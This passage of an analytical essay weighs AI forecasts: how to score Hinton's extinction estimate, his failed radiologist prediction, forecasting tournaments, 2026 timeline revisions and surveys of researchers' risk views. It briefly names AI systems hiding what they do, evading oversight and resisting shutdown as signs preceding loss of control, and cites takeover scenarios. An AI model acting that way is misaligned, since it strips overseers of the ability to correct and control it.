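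Other researchers have questioned whether the weights help on new questions. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights, and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they extended the set to 40. Cooke replies that this test is unfair because removing a question raises the weight of the experts who got it wrong, and the test then relies more on those experts to answer it. He is right about the bias, and his later tests hold back several questions at a time to reduce it.

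Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, also criticised the model. In a reply with the same title, Cooke (2015) objected that they had ignored a great deal of published data. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only controlled experiments can show whether weighting experts unequally is worthwhile. Cooke helped produce much of the favourable evidence, so independent tests would be useful. Neither side can check the method on the real questions, where it matters most, because people seldom learn the answers.

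*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether reputation, a much easier basis for weighting experts than measured performance, predicts accuracy. In six workshops, 123 specialists in medicine, ecology and related fields rated one another's expertise and then answered factual questions. They largely agreed about who the leading experts were, even after introductions of about a minute each, but status did not significantly predict accuracy in any workshop. The workshops were small, however, and pooling the final answers from all six gives a positive correlation of about 0.18 between status and accuracy, just short of statistical significance. Reputation may therefore be a slight guide to accuracy, but the group's average answer after discussion was usually at least as accurate as that of its most respected member.

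Experts need to be tested even when they agree. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined 40 expert panels and found that agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. He advises people to look for better experts rather than larger groups of them.

### Why nobody can score Hinton's estimate

Before applying any of these methods to Hinton's extinction estimate, someone would have to decide which event he is estimating, because news reports describe it differently. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* gives 10% to 20% as the chance that AI systems "will take over". Madhyamam Online's *AI could pose an existential threat* reports the same figure, from a BBC interview, as the chance that AI wipes out humanity, possibly within 30 years. Another Fortune article describes it as the chance that AI wipes people out once somebody has built superintelligence. A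 takeover might leave people alive, and if superintelligence had a 50% chance of arriving, a 15% risk after its arrival would be a 7.5% risk overall.

In 2024 Hinton said that he personally thought the risk was above 50%, and that his figure of 10% to 20% allowed for the views of the people he knew who were less worried. He has never claimed much precision for the figure. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that anybody who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

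Suppose a scientist gives a 15% chance of human extinction by the end of 2054. If humanity survives, his Brier score will be 0.0225, and someone who said 1% will get a better score of 0.0001. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to work out the scores, so any recorded score will favour the lower forecast. The Brier score normally rewards honesty, but in this case a forecaster who cared only about her record should say 0% whatever she believed.

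Survival would also be weak evidence against him. He gives it a probability of 85% and the sceptic gives it 99%, so it would shift the odds in the sceptic's favour by a factor of only about 1.16.

Repeated trials would solve this problem if anyone could hold them. If the true risk were 10% in each of *n* independent and comparable cases, the chance of seeing no disaster at all would be 0.9ⁿ. This falls below 5%, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis, only at the 29th case:

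0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047.

Rejecting a rate of 20% would take 14 cases, and rejecting a rate of 1% would take 299, but humanity has only one. Counting each year as a separate case would not help, because AI systems change, and a safe year with weak systems is hardly comparable to a year with much stronger ones.

A warning may also prevent the event it predicts, which makes its accuracy hard to judge. In the 1990s, programmers warned that many computers stored years as two digits and might fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Many people concluded that there had been no real danger, while many programmers concluded that the repairs had worked. Countries that had prepared less also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, but those countries were using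 software that others had already fixed.

If experts correctly warn that each of 100 separate dangers has a 15% chance of causing harm if nobody acts, and governments then remove 80% of each risk, about three of the disasters will happen instead of fifteen. Anyone who compares the 15% forecast with the 3% outcome will call the experts alarmists, although their forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

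But people who were simply wrong can say the same thing. LeCompte lists seven excuses that Tetlock's experts made for failed forecasts, including that the predicted outcome had almost happened and that, given the stakes, they had made the right mistake. Hedgehogs relied on such excuses more than foxes did. A person who issues a warning can avoid needing the excuse by saying in advance how likely the harm is if nobody acts, and which actions would make it less likely.

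### Forecasts that people can score

Forecasts about the near future are the easiest to score. Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get*, reports Hinton's forecast that AI would improve during 2026 and become able to "replace many other jobs". The forecast has a date, but "many" and "able to" are open to dispute. A version that anyone could score might give a 70% probability that US employment in call centres will be at least 10% lower in December 2027 than in December 2025, according to official statistics. Hinton seems to prefer short horizons. Fore (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right*, reports that when looking ten years ahead he said, "We have no idea what's going to happen."

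A small number of such forecasts can expose overconfidence. Suppose someone says 90% about each of 20 independent events whose true frequency is 70%. If 90% were right, she would have less than a 5% chance of being wrong five or more times. With a true frequency of 70%, that chance is about 76%, so 20 clear forecasts would probably be enough to expose her overconfidence.

A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one event if another happens, and scorers ignore it if the condition isn't met. Hinton could state the probability that an AI agent will cause at least a billion dollars of damage by the end of 2028 if Congress passes a testing law, and the probability if it doesn't. The difference would show how much he expects the law to help, which a warning usually leaves out. Only one forecast would be scored, so nobody could check the difference directly. It may also be misleading,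 because Congress is more likely to pass a law when the danger is already growing. Even so, both probabilities would be on record before anyone knew the outcome, and a warning that people acted on would no longer look false just because the disaster didn't happen.

The remaining option is to forecast signs that should appear before a catastrophe. Axios lists abilities that would need to improve greatly before people could lose control of AI: planning over long periods without help, hiding what it does, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Testers could turn each into a question with a date and a definite threshold.

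How much a sign should change someone's estimate of the risk from AI depends on how much more likely the sign is if disaster is coming than if it isn't. Suppose someone starts at 15% and thinks a sign has an 80% chance of appearing by 2030 if AI is heading for disaster and a 40% chance otherwise. If it appears, the odds double and the estimate rises to about 26%. If it doesn't, the odds fall by two-thirds and the estimate drops to about 6%. Hinton and LeCun would probably disagree about the 80% and the 40%, but if they wrote their numbers down beforehand, neither could later claim to have expected whatever happened.

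A good record on such questions would be evidence of skill, because forecasting ability lasts. *Superforecasters* are people selected for unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, and about 70% of those in one of Tetlock's tournaments kept that status the following year, according to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). In his earlier study, the experts who did better on short-term questions also did better on long-term ones and on subjects outside their own. However, Tetlock said in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret* that researchers still disagree about how well calibration training in one area, such as judging poker hands, carries over to others. Forecasting human extinction is also much less like forecasting next year's job figures than any of the expert forecasts Tetlock could check.

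## What AI researchers have predicted and what happened

AI researchers have often been wrong about the future of their field, both by expecting too much and by expecting too little. Some pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s expected machines to match people within a few decades. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, perhaps ten, but the United States now has more radiologists than it did then. Since about 2022, however, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve, and language models have done things that prominent sceptics had said they could not do.

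### Early forecasts

Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky were as prominent in the AI of their day as Hinton is now. Both won the Turing Award, and Simon also won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences. In 1957 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, thirty years after that deadline, and the theorem took even longer. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Minsky predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

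Most of Simon and Minsky's colleagues were apparently more careful. When the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, the majority did not expect human-level AI by 2014. People still quote Simon and Minsky because they were famous and badly wrong, so their predictions don't represent what AI researchers in general believed.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They reported that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and that both groups most often chose a date 15 to 25 years ahead. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the comparison of experts with non-experts rests on a spreadsheet error, which Armstrong and Sotala accept. They had apparently mistaken a column about how each person arrived at a prediction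 for one about whether that person was an expert. Schmidhuber, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and three others were counted in both groups.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who made them. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive* reports that 54% of predictions by people working specifically on human-level AI put its arrival 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The data are sparse, but the groups seem to differ. People who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so the most optimistic group isn't necessarily the best informed.

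### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton made his most famous forecast at a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, where he said that people "should stop training radiologists now". A physician writing in The New Republic recalls Hinton saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten. Hinton also compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. The economist Joshua Gans was there and found the argument compelling. He remembers that Bengio and another leading researcher, Richard Sutton, were on stage with Hinton and did not object.

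Hinton's forecast about radiologists therefore had two deadlines, 2021 and 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, cites an economist's estimate that the number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% since he made it. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic had increased its radiology staff by 55%, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

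If American hospitals had followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, the country's current shortage of them would be worse. Hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025, and training takes five or six years. If they had stopped taking trainees in 2017, the first missing group would have finished in about 2022, and the country would now have roughly 5,000 fewer radiologists.

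Gans argues that Hinton's expertise covered his prediction that AI would take over the reading of scans but not his advice that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The distinction is useful, though it understates Hinton's mistake about the technology. Hinton argued that a network would get far more experience than any doctor could, which is true for common conditions. But most of the tools companies went on to build look for a single finding in one type of image, such as nodules in a chest scan, while one catalogue of radiology has nearly 20,000 terms for disorders and findings. Many of these conditions are so rare that there are too few labelled images to train a network. Hinton understood as well as anyone how much data a network needs, so part of the mistake lay within his own field.

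By the second deadline, he was partly right about the technology. Smithsonian Magazine reports that some tools now interpret images as well as trained radiologists, and sometimes better. Human readers make mistakes in an estimated 3% to 5% of cases, so there is room for improvement. But even a tool that is more accurate on average makes some errors that no radiologist would, as Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University told Knowable Magazine, so someone still has to catch those errors.

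The error about jobs was larger and had less to do with neural networks. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis. They also supervise examinations, discuss results with other doctors and teach, and some perform procedures. Suppose that reading scans takes a share *s* of the work, AI removes a fraction *f* of that reading time, and the number of scans grows by *g*. If the rest of the work grows in line with the scans, the number of radiologists needed changes by a factor of

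(1 + *g*) × (1 − *s* × *f*).

Radiology caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If reading scans takes one third of radiologists' time and AI halves that time, hospitals need about 4% more radiologists than before (1.25 × 5/6 ≈ 1.04). Even if Hinton had been completely right about the technology and AI did all the reading, hospitals would need only about a sixth fewer (1.25 × 2/3 ≈ 0.83).

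People could have learned this in 2016 by asking what radiologists do. Gans and two fellow economists asked that question for a book on AI and concluded that humans would keep at least five roles in the short and medium term, though radiologists would not necessarily fill them.

### How Hinton explains the mistake

In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His claim that he meant only image analysis is hard to reconcile with his 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, which makes sense only if analysing images is more or less the whole job.

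Hinton is franker in the second account, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He called it a bad prediction and said he had not foreseen that cheaper readings would lead doctors to order more scans. He also said he had known too little about the job. His idea of a radiologist came from a former student who didn't particularly like people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but said he didn't know whether there would be more radiologists or fewer.

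He also said he had thought of it as just a lecture at a hospital, not a public statement. He did say it at a hospital, but he then repeated it on camera at a conference and again to the *New Yorker*, where Mukherjee (2017) quoted it in *AI versus MD*.

In the same interview, Hinton made a new forecast that AI will replace everyone who answers the phone in a call centre. He now considers whether lower prices will increase demand, and thinks that in this case they won't. The interviewer objected that, according to the industry, AI takes the simple calls and staff spend longer on the difficult ones. Hinton may be right, but he gave no date, and his description of the workers as badly trained and badly paid is not much more detailed than his earlier description of radiologists.

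Gans argues that people should be less afraid for other jobs because radiology, which looked like the job most exposed to AI, is doing well. But radiologists have protection that most workers lack, because the American public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

### Forecasts that came true, and things sceptics ruled out

Hinton's long bet on neural networks was a far better and far more important forecast than the one about radiologists, but it is harder to score because he never attached a date or a probability to it. Some of his other forecasts did have dates. In May 2015 he told the *Guardian* that computers would have common sense within a decade. There is no agreed test for common sense, but the chatbots of 2025 could answer most everyday questions about how the world works, so this was roughly right. Later in 2015 he told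 the *New Yorker* that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070. In 2023 he changed that to between 5 and 20 years, without much confidence. By his own later judgement, the 2070 forecast was much too late, though he made it within about a year of the radiologist forecast, which was much too early.

LeCun has made some unusually clear claims about what language models cannot do. In a podcast in January 2022, he said everybody knows that if you push a table, an object on it will move too, but no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Within about a year, language models were answering questions about situations like this. By then his example had appeared online, so the models could have learned it there, but they also handled new variations on it.

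In 2023 he offered a mathematical argument. A language model writes one word (or piece of a word) at a time. If each word has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and nothing can bring it back, then an answer of *n* words stays correct with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

By LeCun's argument, a language model that gets one word in a thousand wrong has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting a 10,000-word answer right. The algebra is right, and it implies that long chains of reasoning are hopeless. But it assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, and newer models often notice their mistakes and go back to correct them. LeCun's distinction between "pure" language models and systems that search partly defends his argument. In January 2025 he made the more testable forecast that within five years nobody in their right mind would use today's kind of language model as the central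 part of an AI system.

AI has advanced in mathematics much faster than doubters expected. According to Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, AI struggled to add four-digit numbers in 2023 and won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In September 2026 it took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which an American institute had offered a million dollars each. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted anything like this. Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

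Forecasters also underestimated progress in programming. Todd predicted that the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming problems, would be 23% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasters expected. AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

Marcus has been right about other things, and few sceptics have made predictions as precise as his. After Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Marcus offered him a large bet in 2024 that it would not be, and it wasn't. He also has a bet with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027.

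In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He thinks that was probably true at the time, but says it no longer is. In August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a major forecasting contest.

Sceptics have done better on AI's economic effects. Todd and most of the forecasters he reviewed expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and there hasn't been one. Radiologists' jobs, for example, have remained even though the machines improved a great deal.

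### The 2022 tournament

The tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022 is a better source on how well experts in general forecast AI than anecdotes about Hinton and LeCun. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers. They gave probabilities, tried to change one another's minds, and could earn money for accuracy and for good arguments. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that they disagreed widely and barely converged. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

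By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
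| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. All four results depended mainly on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one forecast than to four, and they probably favour the experts by around 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the probabilities would give about 65 to 1, but that treats the results as independent.

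Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, because the experts did worse on topics other than AI. The median expert expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The experts in the tournament seem to have leaned towards predicting rapid change in both AI and carbon removal, which improved their AI forecasts but made their climate forecasts worse. Tetlock's political experts also leaned towards predicting rapid change.

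Individual participants in the tournament did much better than educated members of the public, but they failed to beat simple rules that assumed nothing would change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

The correlations between participants' accuracy on these short-run questions and their estimates of long-term risks, including extinction, were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The tournament therefore doesn't show that better forecasters are either more or less worried about AI. It was a weak test, though, because there were only 38 questions, many of them about unlikely events that did not happen, and participants did not differ much in accuracy.

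Because the experts came closer on AI progress, it is reasonable to trust them more on the part of the extinction estimate that depends on how soon very capable systems arrive. It is much less reasonable to trust them more on whether people will keep control of those systems, which none of the 38 questions measured. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people from the two camps to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%.

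### The current panel

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a panel that answers new questions about once a month. It includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, and about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the questions from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform very good professionals at almost all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

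The panel has also underestimated how fast AI would improve. One question was about the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the record reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Forecasts for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, were also too low. Todd, a panel member who expected faster progress than most of the others, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94% by September.

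Over nine months, the superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did, which narrowed the gap between the two groups.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that by 2100 AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. If someone accepts both numbers and ignores the cases in between, raising their probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60% would raise their estimate of the overall risk from 3.6% to 6.8%. Repeated surprises about the speed of progress are therefore a good reason for them to worry more, but can't take their estimate above 10%.

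### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the boldest in the group, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected this in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

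Their main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and attributed most of the increase to the company's use of its own AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

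On 13 November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change in his forecast. Earlier in the year he would have said that AI far cleverer than people was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The results in mathematics impressed him most. He argues that AI research also consists largely of well-defined problems with checkable answers, so AI should improve at it in the same way.

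These revisions are weaker evidence than two separate changes of mind would be, because Patel also relies on METR's report and thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for helping him write his essay. Tadepalli, who had written an explainer largely supporting METR's findings, objects in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that they concern only AI research. He argues that a system could excel at that and still lack the data to master medicine or law. He also thinks that more computing power for experiments may explain much of the acceleration.

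The forecasters now disagree about dates, and readers can check their predictions fairly soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Paul Christiano gives a one in three chance that AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

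Changing one's mind quickly is a virtue in a forecaster, as Tetlock's foxes showed, but the old forecasts still count after new ones replace them. A model's forecast that put the probability of what happened below 4% was a bad one, even if the model's makers were admirably open about it.

### A fair score sheet

AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true. The four that failed were Hinton's about radiologists, Musk's about AI smarter than any human, Altman's about AI agents joining the workforce in 2025, and Amodei's about AI writing 90% of code. These results would lead a reader to conclude that people exaggerate what AI can do, which is the opposite of what they would conclude from Todd's review.

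Both can be accurate, because they cover different forecasts. The most publicized predictions tend to be the boldest, so many of them will fail even when the field is moving quickly. Todd mostly used questions that a panel had answered before anyone knew the outcome, which is fairer, though he chose which ones to discuss. He also found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Advances they expected in six months generally took six to eighteen months.

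A fair record of one person's predictions should follow a set rule for which claims to include, such as every dated claim in an interview or lecture since 2010, and whoever applies the rule should not know how the claims turned out. The record should quote the exact words, including hedges. Counting Hinton's "it might be ten years" changes the result for his prediction about the technology, but not for the one about jobs. Claims about what machines can do should be recorded separately from claims about employment and advice to hospitals. Each forecast should also be compared with a simple trend, because predicting what the trend would have predicted takes no skill. Someone who assumed in 2016 that hospitals would continue to need radiologists would have made a more accurate forecast than Hinton did.

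Forecasters who revise a prediction should keep the original on record, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did for their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and later raised the figure to about 75%. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% from the start, but they published both numbers.

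A first attempt at a sheet for Hinton, far from complete, might look like this:

| Year | Forecast | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Computers will have common sense within a decade | 2025 | Roughly right, but with no agreed test |
| 2015 | No human-level AI before 2070 | 2070 | Open, but he has abandoned it |
| 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Wrong for 2021, partly right for 2026 |
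| 2016 | Hospitals can stop training radiologists | At once | Wrong |
| 2023 | AI will surpass people in 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 | Open |

Counting only dated predictions has a real drawback, since it leaves out Hinton's bet on neural networks, which was the best call of his career. The record also has far too few settled predictions to show whether he is well calibrated, and two of them come from the same remark. Hinton could add to it much faster by answering the questions that the Forecasting Research Institute already puts to its panel, some of which are settled within a year.

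## Whether the prominent researchers speak for the field

Hinton's record as a forecaster is too short to show how far to trust him, but a warning is more credible if most other experts agree with it. In surveys, most AI researchers give at least a small probability to AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad, so Hinton and Bengio are not unusual in taking the danger seriously. Their extinction estimates are higher than most, though, and many of their colleagues would like AI to advance faster. Agreement among many experts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people with the same training and reading tend to make the same mistakes.

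### What the surveys asked

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, ran the survey behind most news stories on this subject. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, offering each $50 to take part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that 2,778 people did, or 15% of those with a working address.

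For one question, respondents had to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (the survey's example was human extinction). The median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%.

Most respondents also answered one of three further questions, which the software picked at random. Each asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the wording of the cause or the period varied:

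| Cause or period | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The median probability that AI would end humanity was 5% among respondents asked about AI advances in general and 10% among those asked only about losing control of AI. The second figure should have been lower, because losing control is only one way in which AI could end humanity. However, the two groups' answers were closer than the medians suggest. People prefer round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of a group answers 10% or more. The share giving such answers differed between the groups by only about 4 percentage points, which could be chance.

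O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, describe a larger survey by University College London (UCL), whose first results came out in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). In the summer of 2024 they wrote to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers in a public archive since 2020, and offered no payment. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 responses they analysed came from about 4% of those invited.

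The UCL team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common category, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) investigates the reasons behind such opinions. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading conference, and 111 replied. Of these, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

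These surveys are old by the standards of AI. Grace ran another in 2024, but the AI Impacts blog still listed no results from it in May 2026. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark. The respondents' combined forecast in 2023 gave AI a 50% chance of being able to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem by 2050. AI solved one in 2026, so some respondents have presumably changed their minds about other questions too.

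In the most recent figures, from May and June 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Such an event could be far smaller than extinction, and the panel is not a random sample of AI researchers.

### Why the headlines conflict

In the journal version of the AI Impacts paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conclude that concern about existential risk is "widely held within the AI research community". Karanam, writing for the UCL team in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers, "Our survey suggests not." The two conclusions seem to contradict each other.

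But the 5% from AI Impacts is a probability, while the 3% from UCL is a share of people. Suppose that 100 researchers each give extinction a 5% chance and are nearly certain that AI will flood the internet with lies. Their median probability of extinction is 5%, but none of them names it as their main worry. If instead three researchers are sure of extinction and the other 97 rule it out, the median probability is zero, but 3% name extinction as their main worry.

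The results are quite similar where the questions are similar. AI Impacts also asked how much concern eleven developments deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. AI with badly set goals ranked lower. Researchers can evidently think extinction is possible and still worry more about false information.

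The UCL ranking also depends on how the team grouped the answers. The team counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and about human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together the three account for up to 8.4% of the answers, about as many as misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues also combine four categories of bad or careless use, for a total of nearly 25%. Karanam mentions that more people worried about control than about existential risk, though not in the headline.

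Even a single survey can produce very different headline figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the AI Impacts survey's mean estimate of a 14.4% risk of extinction in the next 100 years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the 38% of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Both figures are correct, and so is the median of 5%. The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high probabilities.

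O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all, because they say it treats researchers as if they had special access to the future and hides how much they differ. Grace and colleagues agree that AI researchers are not expert forecasters, and they publish the spread of answers as well as the median. Asking for one main worry also has a drawback, since it leaves out a person's other worries. We can only find out whether Hinton's forecast is unusual by asking other researchers for theirs, but the UCL question is better for finding out whether they share his priorities.

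### Framing and self-selection

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected the main complaints about the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and objected that some required respondents to assume machines would one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

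Others pointed to the survey's funding, some of which came from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has backed campaigns about AI's existential risks. Grace told Scientific American that there should be at least one survey of whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, she writes that much of the money went to respondents, to make the sample less biased, and that it would be strange to then bias the survey to please the funders.

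Dietterich's point about the assumption doesn't explain the result, because the three questions in the table omit it and their medians are at least as high. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer, because someone who says 5% may be thinking of a machine takeover, an engineered virus or a slow loss of human influence. Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and that it may be only a small part.

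The format of a question can also change the answers. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave probabilities for an AI catastrophe that were nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that this explains her result, since a researcher who means one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. Her argument is reasonable, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on AI researchers.

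Self-selection is a problem for any survey that most recipients ignore. Margaret Mitchell, the former leader of Google's AI ethics team, didn't reply to her invitation because she doesn't do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected that the survey mostly reached junior people and those keen to be heard. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were indeed less likely to respond, at 69% of the average rate. But Grace and colleagues report that seniority made little difference to the answers of those who did.

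A simple calculation shows how large a bias would matter. About 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. If a share *q* of the people who didn't respond would have done the same, the share among everyone is

0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × *q*.

This is below one half if *q* is below about 49%. The true median would therefore be under 5% if the people who did not respond were only 9 percentage points less likely to give such an answer than those who did.

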